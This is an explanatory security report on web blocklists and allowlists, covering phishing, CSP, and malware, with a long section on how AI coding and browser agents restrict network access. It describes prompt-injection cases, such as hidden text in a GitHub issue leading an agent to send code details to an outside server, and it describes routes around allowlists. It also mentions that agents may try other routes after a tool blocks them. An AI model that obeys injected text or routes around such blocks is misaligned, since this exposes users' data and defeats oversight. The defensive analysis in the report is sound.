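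Blocking a server's numeric (IP) address instead of its name doesn't solve this. Almost all the phishing sites' IP addresses belonged to content delivery networks and similar services, which deliver pages for many websites, so blocking one address could also cut off legitimate sites. Reputable hosts create a similar problem, and *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) reports that Google had blocklisted almost none of the malicious documents on them.

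Phishing sites can evade the checking step by cloaking, which means showing the phishing page to likely victims and something harmless, such as an error message, to visitors that look like a security company's crawler. The crawler finds nothing wrong, so the address stays off the list. Oest and colleagues describe cloaking as the norm among modern phishing sites and cite earlier work showing that it significantly delays browser warnings. In the April 2023 test by Pourmohamad and colleagues, cloaked sites remained largely unblocked, while about half of the sites that showed everyone the same page were on the list after a week.

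One response is to examine the page in the visitor's browser, where the attacker has to show the real content for the attack to work. Chrome downloads two models, one that scores the page's text and structure and another that scores its appearance. If either score is high enough, Chrome warns the user and sends a report to Google, which may then add the address to the list for everyone else. Google has since added a language model that runs on the user's device and checks for signs of fake technical support pages. Like the heuristics in antivirus software, these models can catch a page that nobody has listed, but they can also raise false alarms.

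Another response is to block a whole campaign at once. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address, looks for features it shares with related sites, and writes a rule that covers them all. Its rules matched 77,391 addresses that weren't in the original data, or about 750 per campaign. Later, 80.5% of these addresses were flagged as malicious by at least one of 90 security products.

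The system's developers found no false positives when they compared its rules with a list of the most popular websites. Small legitimate sites that share a hosting company or a page template with a phisher are more likely than popular sites to match a broad rule by accident. An entry for one exact address avoids this problem because it matches only that address.

### Overblocking and the strictness setting

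The best-known test of overblocking is *See No Evil*, a 2002 study by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a US health policy organisation. The foundation's researchers imitated teenagers' web searches and collected 2,467 pages of health information and 516 pornographic ones. They then tried to open the pages through seven filters set to different levels of strictness. Six of the filters were common in schools and libraries.

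| Filter setting | Health pages blocked | Pornographic pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

Suppose a library's filter checks 1,000 pornographic pages and 1,000 health pages. Changing it from the least to the most restrictive setting blocks another 40 pornographic pages and another 226 health pages. That is a bad tradeoff for almost any library, but the person choosing the setting may never find out, because the main sign of overblocking is that readers give up.

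The 1.4% average understated how often the filters blocked pages on some subjects. At the same setting, they blocked about 10% of the health pages found by searching for terms such as "condoms" and "safe sex", so an agent researching sexual health would have met refusals about seven times as often as the average suggested. Filters have changed a great deal since 2002, so these percentages are out of date, but a filter can still have a low overall error rate and a much higher one for a particular subject.

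A filter that judges content needs a cutoff for what to block. For example, it might score each page on how likely it is to be pornographic and block every page above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more pornography, but the pornographic pages it still misses look increasingly like ordinary ones, so each further reduction blocks more harmless pages for every additional pornographic one. Stricter settings on category filters often also block whole new subjects, which makes overblocking worse if the administrator only wanted better coverage of the original subject.

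As with antivirus rules, false alarms can outnumber real detections when malicious sites are rare. The system built by Kaur and colleagues wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 harmless sites in a test, or about 3%, but only 12 of roughly 549,000 during its month on the open web. At the test's error rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 17,000 sites that month, or four for every real scam. The harmless sites in the test were shops, lenders and employers that resembled the scams, while most sites on the web look nothing like them. False alarms will therefore probably fall mainly on honest businesses in the same trades as the scammers, and a shopping agent may need those businesses' sites.

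Category filters also differ from one another. *Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits* (Vallina, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 services that classify websites, using more than 4.4 million host names. Some services had a category for over 90% of the names and others for less than 1%. Agreement between their labels was low, and the researchers judged most of the services unsuitable for finding specialised kinds of content.

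So two employers who both block gambling may block quite different sites. How they treat unclassified sites also matters. If a service classifies half of the sites that people visit, permitting the rest leaves a large gap, but blocking the rest turns the blocklist into something close to an allowlist that an outside company wrote. Some agent browsers already use lists of sensitive subjects, so their developers must also decide how to treat unclassified sites.

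### How much work the lists take

The figures from Lee and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the upkeep. Their feed supplied 286,237 phishing addresses in five months, or about 1,900 a day. The pages stayed online for an average of 54 hours after entering the feed, although the median was only 5.5 hours because a minority lasted for weeks. At these rates, about 4,300 of the pages would be online at any moment. (The paper's separate averages for listed and unlisted sites imply a shorter overall lifetime of about 40 hours, which would reduce this to around 3,100.)

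A list containing only live pages would therefore be fairly short, but its maintainers would have to replace about 44% of it every day. If they never deleted anything, the list would have 286,237 entries after five months, and about 98.5% of them would be dead. Deleting entries quickly is risky because 3.2% of the sites came back after they had stopped responding. But keeping old entries can be unfair to owners who have since repaired their hacked websites.

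Checking all of these addresses by hand would be expensive and not very accurate. Kaur and colleagues gave two people with experience of scam sites up to two minutes to judge each of 120 websites. The pair identified 37 of the 60 scams, reached no conclusion about 13 and judged the other 10 to be harmless. At two minutes each, checking 1,900 addresses would take 63 hours of work a day, and the checkers would have to work through the night because half the pages would be gone within six hours.

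Automation makes this much faster. The researchers' system took a median of 44 seconds to investigate a site, so it could check a day's worth of addresses from the feed in about 23 hours, or roughly one hour with the 24 parallel investigations they ran on two workstations. Finding the addresses remains the larger job. The system processed 21.7 million domains and investigated 552,809 working websites to find 4,042 scams, or about 137 websites for each scam.

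### Why blocklists are still useful

Schools and small companies can use a shared blocklist that none of them could maintain alone. *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Li and Bawa, 2024) reports that Safe Browsing protects more than 5 billion devices, checks over 10 billion addresses and files a day and shows more than 3 million warnings. One new entry can protect all of those devices, and an organisation that uses the list pays almost nothing for its upkeep. An allowlist is harder to share because it depends on what each organisation's staff or agents need to do.

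By those figures, a list of malicious addresses rarely gets in people's way, since only about one check in 3,300 leads to a warning. Most of the warnings are presumably correct, because Pourmohamad and colleagues describe blocklists as highly accurate with few false positives. Even a good allowlist would refuse far more requests. Warnings generally work when they appear. The phishing attacks that Oest and colleagues followed were at most a tenth as effective about seven hours after detection as they had been earlier.

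A blocklist makes the most sense when nobody can say in advance which sites a task will need. An agent looking for a spare part for an old washing machine may have to visit small shops, repair forums and manufacturers that its developer has never heard of. An allowlist would block most of them, so the practical alternative to a blocklist is probably no list. Blocking a third of scam sites after a week is then a real benefit for very little effort, but it is far too little protection for an agent that can also spend its user's money without asking.

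A blocklist can also back up an allowlist, as antivirus software does for application control. If criminals break into a permitted website and put a phishing page on it, a shared blocklist may contain the page's address before the allowlist's maintainers notice.

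## Allowlists of web addresses before AI agents

Many reputable services will host a file or a page for anyone who opens an account, and an allowlist of host names that includes such a service permits everything on it. An attacker therefore often doesn't need to break into a permitted website. People wrote such lists for websites and office networks long before AI agents existed. The most thorough measurements of them concern Content Security Policy (CSP), a browser feature that lets a website list the hosts its scripts may come from.

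### How Content Security Policy works

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script into another website's page, for example by writing it in a comment that the site displays without first making it harmless. The visitor's browser can't tell this script from the site's own code, so it runs both with the same access. The attacker may then be able to read the visitor's account or act in the visitor's name. Prompt injection works for much the same reason, because a language model may not distinguish an attacker's instructions from legitimate ones.

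CSP is a second barrier for when a site has failed to keep such a script out. The site sends a short policy with each page, and the browser enforces it:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' scripts.example.com; object-src 'none'
```

The entries after `script-src` are an allowlist. `'self'` stands for the page's own origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port that a browser treats as one site. The browser also runs scripts from scripts.example.com but refuses them from any other host. It also refuses scripts written directly into the page, because an attacker's text usually ends up there. The last part blocks plug-ins, which could otherwise run code by another route.

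An attacker who gets text into this page can therefore load only scripts that the listed hosts serve. This protects visitors as long as those scripts are harmless, but Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) explain in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* that many hosts serve scripts an attacker can use. Some hosts have addresses that return a script containing part of the request, so whoever writes the request can influence the script. Others offer popular programming libraries that treat text in the page as instructions. Neither practice endangers the host itself, so its owner has little reason to stop, and the owner may not know which sites have listed it.

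Later versions of CSP allow sites to list a single folder or file, which should reduce this problem. However, browsers don't enforce that restriction after a redirect, because doing so could leak private information. If one listed host redirects visitors to any address they choose, an attacker may be able to use it to load any file from another listed host.

### What a crawl of the web found

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google used the company's search index, which covered about 106 billion pages on a billion host names. Roughly 1.7 million hosts had a policy. Many of these policies were identical, so the researchers automatically checked the 26,011 distinct ones for known weaknesses.

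| Policies | Number | Listed at least one unsafe host | Gave no real protection against XSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Enforced policies meant to stop XSS | 22,425 | 79.2% | 94.7% |
| Strict policies, without the most obvious gaps | 2,437 | 41.7% | 51.1% |

Most of the policies behind the 94.7% figure would have failed even with a perfect list of hosts. Among the enforced policies meant to stop XSS, 87.6% contained a setting called `unsafe-inline`, which permits scripts written directly into the page. Developers often keep this setting because removing it can mean rewriting much of their site.

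The strict policies are a fairer test of host lists, because their developers had avoided that setting and hadn't permitted scripts from every host. Even so, 41.7% of them listed a host that an attacker could use to get around the policy. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers counted only weaknesses that a program could find.

Of the 15 hosts that policies listed most often, 14 undermined the policies that listed them. Twelve did so in any policy, and two only if the policy also had another risky setting. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google and four to Yandex, the Russian search company, so a host wasn't necessarily safe to list just because its owner was well known. Repairing the worst hosts wouldn't have helped much. Ten hosts were enough to undermine 68% of all the policies, but with those ten repaired, the remaining hosts would still have undermined 66%.

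The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the longest listed 512. Very short lists were fairly safe, but longer ones were much less so. If each host independently had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of serving something an attacker could use, a list of one host would have a 5% chance of failing, a list of 12 would have a 46% chance, and a list of 50 would have a 92% chance. Real sites tend to list the same popular hosts, so the chances aren't independent across sites, but each added host still gives an attacker another opportunity.

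### Trusting scripts instead of hosts

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that a secure list of hosts was infeasible for a complex site, and proposed that sites approve individual scripts instead. The server makes up a random value, called a nonce, each time it sends a page. It puts the nonce in the policy and attaches it to every script it wants the browser to run:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-k7Qx2mV9' 'strict-dynamic'; object-src 'none'
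```

The browser runs a script only if the script carries the right nonce. Someone who posts a comment can't know which nonce the server will choose later, so a script in the comment won't run, even if it comes from a reputable host. Since a page's scripts often load further scripts, the researchers also introduced `'strict-dynamic'`, which allows scripts loaded by an approved script to run too. CSP also accepts hashes, which suit scripts that never change.

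Google began using a list of allowed hosts for Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users, in February 2015 and had to make five major changes that year. The list grew to 15 long entries and still contained at least one that an attacker could use. After Google switched to nonces with `'strict-dynamic'`, the policy had needed no further changes by the time the researchers published.

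Nonces don't help if an attacker's text ends up inside an approved script, or if an approved script takes the address of the next script from the attacker's text. In the second case, a host list would limit where the next script could come from. A site can have both protections by sending two policies, because the browser then requires each script to satisfy both. The server also has to choose a new nonce for every response, but in a later crawl, 598 of the 2,271 sites with nonces reused one. This can happen when a cache sends out stored copies of a page.

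Sites have been slow to adopt the replacement. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 report on the state of the web, finds CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Most of these sites use it for other purposes, such as making browsers load everything over an encrypted connection. Among policies with script rules, about 20% use nonces, up from fewer than 1% in the 2016 crawl, and 10% use `'strict-dynamic'`. But 92% of the policies with script rules still contain `unsafe-inline`. Browsers can ignore that setting when a nonce is present, but at least about 72% of these policies have the setting without a nonce.

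Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* has the most recent figures, covering 819,002 popular sites that responded on one day in June 2026. About 21% had a Content Security Policy. Of all those policies, including ones with no script rules, 24.7% used nonces, 1.6% used `'strict-dynamic'` and 46.8% contained `unsafe-inline`. Report URI sells a service that helps sites improve their policies, so it benefits from drawing attention to weak ones, but the counts are consistent with slow adoption. Large companies with the staff to do the work are further along, and Report URI lists Dropbox, Cloudflare, Meta and Reddit among those using nonces.

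### Malware that uses reputable services

Host allowlists can also limit outgoing traffic. An office network that permits connections only to listed hosts can stop malware from sending stolen files to its operator or receiving instructions. Attackers can get around this by communicating through a listed service that the office needs.

Yao, Fuller and colleagues, in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, measured how often malware does this. They randomly sampled 1,000 Windows malware files from each year from 2020 to 2022 and analysed which hosts each file would contact and why. They didn't count malware that opened a well-known site only to check that the internet connection worked. They assumed that an attacker controlled any host that was not among the million most popular sites or that a security company rated as untrusted.

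| Year | Used only reputable services | Used both | Used only attackers' servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53 | 5 | 942 |
| 2021 | 141 | 16 | 843 |
| 2022 | 173 | 14 | 813 |

Over the three years, 12.2% of the malware files used only reputable services, so an allowlist containing every reputable service in the study would still have cut most of the malware off from its operators. But the share of files that used only attackers' servers, and so would have lost all contact, fell from 94% to 81% in two years. The attackers in the study were mostly not facing strict allowlists, so an office that adopts one shouldn't expect the same result against attackers who know about it.

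The researchers also studied a larger set, which included 7,000 files that a security company already suspected of using reputable services. They confirmed 893 cases involving 29 services. These cases don't show how common the practice is, because most of the files were already under suspicion. Google Drive was the most popular service, with 263 files downloading and running a program from it. Other malware fetched instructions from Pastebin or Telegram, or sent information about its victims to Discord or Slack. Many offices would have good reasons to allow several of these services.

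The services can delete an attacker's files only after learning about them. On average, 253 days passed between an attacker putting material on a service and someone first submitting the related malware to VirusTotal, a scanning service.

SC Media's *Web services increasingly leveraged in malware attacks* reports a higher figure from the security company Recorded Future, which found that at least 25% of more than 400 malware families had used legitimate web services over two years. The figure counts families, which are groups of related malware, so a rare family has as much weight as a common one. The higher figure therefore isn't evidence that the practice has doubled since Yao and colleagues measured it.

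### Phishing on free website builders

Free website builders let people make a site without programming and usually give it an address under their own domain. Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh (2022), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains*, followed 31,405 phishing pages on 17 such services for six months. For comparison, they followed the same number on domains that phishers had set up themselves. All the addresses came from posts on Twitter and Facebook.

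| Outcome | On free website builders | On phishers' own domains |
|---|---|---|
| The host removed the page | 29% | 78% |
| Google Safe Browsing listed the page | 18% | 74% |
| Median time until Google listed it | 6 hours | 51 minutes |

The 18% may be too low, because the paper's figures for each of the 17 services imply an average of about 45%. Even at 45%, Google's blocklist was much worse at catching pages on builders.

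One likely reason is that the pages inherited a good reputation. Security tools often treat a new domain as suspicious, and the phishers' own domains had a median age of 71 days. Pages on builders seemed 13.7 years old because the tools measured the age of the builder's domain. They also shared the builder's security certificate, so they didn't appear as new sites in the public certificate logs that some blocklist maintainers watch.

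The builders removed very different shares of the phishing pages. Wix removed 65% and Weebly 59%, with a median removal time of under two hours for Weebly. Google Sites removed 8% and WordPress 5%. An office that permits all four because they are well-known companies is accepting a very different level of risk from each.

Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) counted 256,026 phishing attacks in the year to April 2025 on services that give customers names under a shared domain. That was 13% of the phishing it recorded, down from 24% the year before. Nearly all of the decrease came from Google's services, where the count fell from 258,347 to 30,703. Attacks on the other services rose by about 15% overall, and those on the website builder Webflow rose from 3,067 to 33,418. Phishers can apparently move to another free service easily, so an allowlist's maintainers can't assume that a service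 with little abuse this year will have little next year.

*Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) reports that phishing of this kind grew again in the following year. It explains that companies trust parent domains such as pages.dev, and so implicitly trust every customer's account under them. Over the same period, phishing attacks of all kinds rose from 1.96 million to 4.25 million, according to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*.

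### Different owners under one parent domain

Software can't tell from domain names alone whether two sites have the same owner. One company usually controls every name that ends in its domain, so maps.example.com and shop.example.com probably have the same owner. But kettles.pages.dev and bows.pages.dev may belong to two unrelated Cloudflare customers.

The Public Suffix List, which volunteers maintain with support from Mozilla, lists the domain endings under which different people can register names. It includes official endings such as .com and .co.uk, and privately owned domains whose owners give names to customers, such as pages.dev and github.io. To find the part of an address that one customer controls, software takes the longest listed ending that matches the address and adds the label before it. For photos.kettles.pages.dev, the ending is pages.dev and the customer's part is kettles.pages.dev.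 Browsers use this rule to prevent one customer's site from setting cookies (small files stored in the browser) for all the others.

Someone writing an allowlist can use the same rule to catch entries that are too broad. The entry \*.example.com has a wildcard, an asterisk that matches any name under the domain, and may be reasonable if one company owns all those names. The entry \*.pages.dev permits the sites of every current customer of the hosting service and of everyone who signs up later. About 70% of the script rules in the 2016 crawl had at least one wildcard, and some agent products accept them too.

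The Public Suffix List omits some shared services because private owners have to ask for their domains to be added, and some never do. It also contains only domain names, so it can't separate customers of services such as Google Drive and GitHub's code pages, which keep many customers' material under a single host name and distinguish it by the rest of the address. An entry doesn't mean that a service is dangerous, since most customers of a website builder are presumably honest.

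### Entries that go out of date

A host list needs maintenance even if its author chose every entry well. Researchers who studied archived copies of 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to 2018 found that, at the end of that period, about 10% of the sites with a Content Security Policy (CSP) were still changing it at least once a month. Airbnb tested its first policy in November 2014 and didn't settle on an enforced list of hosts until March 2018. For much of that time, its policy accepted scripts from any host over an encrypted connection.

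CSP has a test mode, much like the audit mode of application control, in which the browser reports forbidden scripts but still runs them. Of the 449 sites that tested restrictions on scripts and other content this way, only 130 (29%) went on to enforce such restrictions. Some of the others may have found in testing that enforcement would break their pages.

Some entries in the archived policies had also become dangerous without anyone editing them. If a company lets its domain expire, someone else can register it and take its place on every allowlist that still includes it. The researchers found 16 listed domains that had expired or that nobody had registered. Another 11 appeared to be misspelled, including one that stayed in the credit agency Experian's policy for seven months. A further 15 pointed to the visitor's local network, where someone else might have been able to answer the request.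 Of the 373 sites that listed domains, 50 (13%) allowed at least one of these at some point.

Outdated entries, like overly broad ones, produce no errors, so developers won't hear about them from users. Maintainers can check their logs for unused entries and look up who owns each domain, but they have to keep doing this for as long as the list is in use. This is much easier with a short list. GitHub moved its scripts to its own hosts, and from late 2015 its list of permitted script hosts had a single entry, which GitHub controlled.

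### The least restrictive service

A host allowlist is only as strong as the least restrictive service on it. Suppose an office permits 20 services. Nineteen publish only their own material, and one is a free website builder. An attacker can get a permitted address by opening an account with the builder, however careful the other 19 services are. The list still forces the attacker to use that builder, which can close the account, but the office depends on how quickly the builder notices. Attackers can reach AI agents through reputable hosts in the same way, sometimes just by posting a comment or a review.

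## How agent products limit which sites an agent can reach

Developers now also use lists of permitted hosts to restrict AI agents, but an agent usually has several ways to reach the web, and each needs its own check. A coding agent may open a page with a built-in tool, run a command that downloads a file, or click through a site in a browser.

### The web-fetch tool

A web-fetch tool is a function that the model calls with an address to get the text of a page. The tool can check the address before requesting the page. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tool first contacts an Anthropic server to check whether the domain is safe. Users can turn this check off in their settings.

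Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, avoids most live pages by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its search tool takes results from an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains. Since the agent doesn't contact the page's own server, an attacker who runs that server can't collect private data included in the requested address. The indexed text may still contain a prompt injection, and OpenAI tells users to treat search results as untrusted. If the user gives Codex full access to the computer, the default changes to live pages.

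A check inside one tool doesn't cover what the agent does by other means. Codex has separate settings for its search tool and for the commands it runs, so an agent whose commands have no network access can still read text from the web through the search tool. If a user turns off web search but gives commands network access, the agent can use commands to fetch pages. When a tool blocks an address, the model typically gets an error message and continues, and it may try one of these other routes.

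### The egress proxy around a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits the files and network connections that programs can use. The agent's commands run inside it, and their traffic leaves through an egress proxy. This covers more than a check inside one tool because the same rules apply to every program that makes a request. In Codex, they apply to scripts and programs, and to any programs they start.

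Most proxies compare the host name with the list. On an encrypted connection they can read little else, because encryption hides the rest of the address and the content. To check more, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again before passing it on.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's open-source software for running the OpenClaw assistant and other agents in a sandbox, decrypts most traffic. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* lists five things a rule can specify: the host, the port, the program making the request, the type of request and the path (the part of the address after the host name). NemoClaw identifies the program by its location and hash, much as strict application control does.

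These rules can be very narrow. On the server that runs NVIDIA's own AI models, NVIDIA's *Network Policies* permits the agent only to list the available models and send chat requests. An attacker who takes control of the agent can't use the server's other functions, even though the server is on the allowlist. But the rule doesn't check chat requests for private information.

A domain's owner chooses which IP address its name points to and can change it at any time, so an attacker who controls an allowed name could point it at a machine inside the user's own network. Codex therefore looks up each name and refuses it if the address is private, even if the name is on the allowlist. OpenAI warns that this check reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the address may change before the connection opens.

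The products handle requests to unlisted hosts differently. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, blocks the request and adds a warning to its pull request, the set of code changes it proposes. According to GitHub, the warning shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so a person learns of the block afterwards. NemoClaw blocks the request and shows it to an operator, who can approve the host for the rest of the session. Codex can ask the user or pass the request to a second model for review.

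### What an entry matches

Entries that look the same can mean different things in different products. The table shows whether some entries would let an agent reach each of two addresses.

| Product and entry | example.com | api.example.com |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's computer: `example.com` | Yes | No |
| Codex on a user's computer: `*.example.com` | No | Yes |
| Codex on a user's computer: `**.example.com` | Yes | Yes |
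| Copilot: `example.com` | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot: `https://example.com/project-1/` | Only that folder, over an encrypted connection | No |

An entry for Cloudflare's `pages.dev` would permit a single host in Codex but every customer's site in Copilot, so someone who copies a list from Codex to Copilot may permit much more than before. In Claude Code, a leading `*.` matches every subdomain. Claude Code's default list includes both `gcr.io` and `*.gcr.io`, presumably because the wildcard doesn't match the bare domain.

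Many products also let users combine permitted and blocked entries. This is a sample rule for Codex:

```
domains = { "*.example.com" = "allow", "files.example.com" = "deny" }
```

The agent can reach shop.example.com because it matches the wildcard. It can't reach files.example.com because a blocked entry always overrides a permitted one. It also can't reach example.com, which matches neither entry. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, blocked entries also take priority in Agentic Workflows, another GitHub product, but there they cover all subdomains of the blocked domain as well. Blocked entries like these form a small blocklist inside an allowlist, as does Microsoft's list of Windows programs that application control should refuse.

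OpenAI (2026) has published a sample of the rules it uses for its own staff's use of Codex. They permit \*.openai.com and a Microsoft login host, block pastebin.com and require approval for unfamiliar domains. Because unlisted sites can be approved, Pastebin has to be blocked by name to prevent someone from approving it in a hurry. Blocking it is sensible because malware has used Pastebin to fetch instructions.

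A redirect can take an agent from a permitted site to one that isn't on the allowlist, and OpenAI notes that many legitimate websites support such redirects. If a fetch tool checks only the first address and then follows the redirect, the agent reaches the unlisted site. A proxy can better prevent this because following a redirect to another host requires a new connection, which the proxy can check like any other.

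Some products also limit the type of request an agent can send. Software normally uses GET to retrieve a page and POST to submit a form or upload something. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can restrict an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which don't normally change anything on the server. NemoClaw lets users set many optional services to "read" or "read-write".

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* illustrates why restricting request types can help. In its example, a user asks Codex to fix a bug described on GitHub, and the description hides an instruction that makes the agent send details of the latest code change to an outside server. The agent sends them in a POST request, so blocking POST would stop it. But a GET request could carry the same details in its URL, so restricting request types is a weak defence against exfiltration unless a list also limits which hosts the agent can reach.

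### Default settings of four coding agents

The table compares the current defaults in the vendors' documentation. Codex has two rows because its local and cloud versions work differently.

| Product | What the agent can reach by default | What happens to other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's computer | Nothing from its commands; web search uses OpenAI's index | Codex asks for approval |
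| Codex cloud | Nothing, once setup has finished | Codex blocks them |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Package registries, code hosts, cloud services and other listed domains | The proxy blocks them |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub, package and container registries, certificate authorities and browser downloads | The firewall blocks them and Copilot adds a warning |
| NemoClaw | A few services that OpenClaw needs, package sources, Hugging Face and a chosen search service | An operator decides |

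A package registry is a site where programmers download software written by others. Three of the five defaults include registries because coding agents need them all the time. Default deny isn't universal, though. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* says that the code editor company's cloud agent has internet access by default, and that customers can restrict its domains.

#### Codex

In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts run with full internet access before the agent starts, so they can install the software a project needs. The scripts can also use any passwords and keys the user has stored for the project. Codex removes these before the agent begins, so hostile text that the agent reads later can't make it reveal them. A malicious package installed during setup might still have access to both the keys and the internet.

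Users who turn on internet access for the agent can start from an empty list or a preset list of 71 allowed domains, or they can leave access unrestricted. The preset includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, and covers far more domains than a typical project uses. OpenAI recommends permitting only the domains and request types that the task requires.

The local version has two switches, one for network access and one for the proxy that enforces the list. If a user turns on only network access, commands can reach the whole internet, and any domain list the user has written has no effect. This mistake is easy to make, and the agent would appear to work perfectly. With both switches on and no domains listed, commands can't reach any outside site.

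#### Claude Code in the cloud

A new cloud environment for Claude Code has a default allowlist of more than 130 entries. Several are broad wildcards, such as \*.amazonaws.com and \*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com, which cover cloud storage shared by many unrelated customers, so an attacker could rent an address that the list permits. Narrower entries would be safer, but many software tools download files from such storage, and Anthropic can't know in advance which addresses each project will need.

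Anthropic also documents three kinds of traffic that bypass the allowlist: requests to GitHub, requests through connectors that link Claude to outside services, and requests to any host for which the user has stored a key. Even an environment with network access set to "None" can therefore make some outside connections. Storing a key for a service also gives the agent access to that service's host, even if the host isn't on the allowlist.

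GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy with more specific rules. The proxy allows requests to GitHub's programming interface (API) only for repositories (code projects) that the user has attached to the session, and it rejects attempts to delete a branch (a separate line of work in a project). The user's real GitHub credentials stay outside the sandbox, so the agent can't leak them. But the proxy doesn't limit which branches the agent can change, and the agent can still read files from unattached public repositories through another host on the default list.

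#### Copilot and NemoClaw

GitHub warns that its firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not setup steps or servers that connect the agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The firewall also works only inside GitHub's environment for running automated tasks. GitHub says that sophisticated attacks may get past it and that customers shouldn't consider it a comprehensive security solution.

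NemoClaw offers four levels of access. "Restricted" starts with only the services that OpenClaw needs, and "Balanced", the default, adds common development services. "Open" adds messaging and office services such as Slack and Outlook. "Personal" lets any program in the sandbox connect to almost any address on the two standard web ports. NVIDIA warns that an agent at this level can send private files to an arbitrary service without prompting anyone. The proxy also stops checking host names, paths and content on those ports, so neither the allowlist nor the more detailed rules apply there.

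NVIDIA shortened its basic list in 2026. In April, NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant* listed GitHub and the messaging service Telegram among the hosts that every sandbox could reach. The current basic list includes neither, so users who need them have to add them. As a result, an agent can send data to fewer places, but everyone who uses GitHub has an extra step.

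A very short default list can backfire, because a frustrated user of Copilot or NemoClaw can turn the restrictions off with a single setting.

### Chrome's lists for each task

A browser agent can do more damage than a web-fetch tool because it may have access to sites where the user is logged in. Browsers normally prevent a page from one origin from reading the user's data on another. An agent that can read and click everywhere could bypass this protection by copying text from one site and typing it into another.

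*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, Google's design for the Gemini agent in Chrome. For each task, Chrome keeps a set of read-only origins and a set of read-writable ones. The agent can read pages from both, but it can click and type only on the read-writable origins.

The agent can move information only from sites it may read to sites where it may write. Suppose a user asks it to find a recipe and put the ingredients in an online supermarket basket. The recipe site is read-only and the supermarket is read-writable. If hidden text in the recipe tells the agent to copy the user's e-mails, the agent can't open the webmail site, which is in neither set. If the text tells the agent to post the user's supermarket orders in the recipe's comments, the agent can't type on the recipe site.

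The browser can enforce part of this by not sending the model any content from outside the two sets. A page often contains frames from other origins, such as advertisements, and the browser sends the model only the frames whose origins are in one of the sets. This is more precise than a host list in a proxy, which would permit or refuse all of an advertiser's traffic and wouldn't control what the model reads.

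A gating function decides which origins enter the sets. The planner, the model that chooses the agent's next steps, proposes an origin, and the gating function checks whether it is relevant to the user's task. The gating function doesn't receive untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. But an attacker may be able to influence the planner's proposals, because the planner reads web pages.

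When the planner tries to open a new origin, a separate model first decides whether to allow it. This model is a variant of what Google calls the User Alignment Critic, which receives a description of the proposed action but not the unfiltered page. It also checks when a page itself tries to send the browser to a new origin, which should cover many redirects. If the critic rejects an action, the planner gets feedback and can try another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

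This gives each task a short allowlist that nobody has to maintain. But the list's quality depends on a model's judgement, and a fraudulent shop might look relevant to a shopping task. Each origin on the list also covers a whole site, so including the supermarket allows its customers' reviews as well as its own pages.

Chrome also has a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking sites and those with personal medical information, and the agent must get the user's confirmation before it opens one. This check compares the site with the list and doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so a web page can't bypass it by persuading the model. The agent also asks before it signs in with a saved password, and it is supposed to pause before purchases, payments and messages.

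The first version Google shipped tracked only the read-writable set of origins, not the separate set that the agent could read but not change. Parker explains that it is hard to find the right balance before seeing how the restrictions affect real tasks. Google also offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries.

### Checking the exact address

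Chrome also requires any address the model writes itself to be a known, public one. ChatGPT has a similar check on full addresses. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it wanted something stronger than a list of trusted sites because of redirects and the false alarms that strict lists cause.

The check relies on a crawler that records public addresses in an index, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data, so an address it has already found on the open web probably doesn't contain anything from a user's conversation.

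For example, the index might contain `shop.example/kettles`. If injected text makes the agent add the user's phone number to the end of that address, the new address almost certainly won't be in the index. A list of hosts would treat the two addresses alike because they share a host. The check also covers requests for images that load without a click, which the user is unlikely to notice.

When ChatGPT warns a user about an address that isn't in the index, it explains that the link isn't verified and may include information from the conversation. Some of these warnings will be false alarms, because a new page may not be in the index yet, and a personal link, such as one for tracking a parcel, should never be in it.

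OpenAI promises only that the check prevents the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through an address it fetches. The page can still be misleading or contain harmful instructions, since someone can add a prompt injection to an old, public page. The check also can't protect users who open an unverified link despite the warning.

Even the choice between two public addresses can reveal something, as a yes or no answer does, but an attacker can learn far more from an address the agent writes freely. Checking addresses against an index of public addresses works well alongside a host allowlist, because the allowlist limits who can receive a request and the index limits how much private data the address can contain.

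### Who maintains the lists

Vendors write the default lists, and their customers add what is missing. OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take some trial and error, and it promises to keep its preset list up to date. An agent that works with many sites can require much more of this testing. Anthropic warns users of a scientific literature search tool that some full-text downloads will fail on networks that permit only listed hosts, because free copies of articles are spread over many websites.

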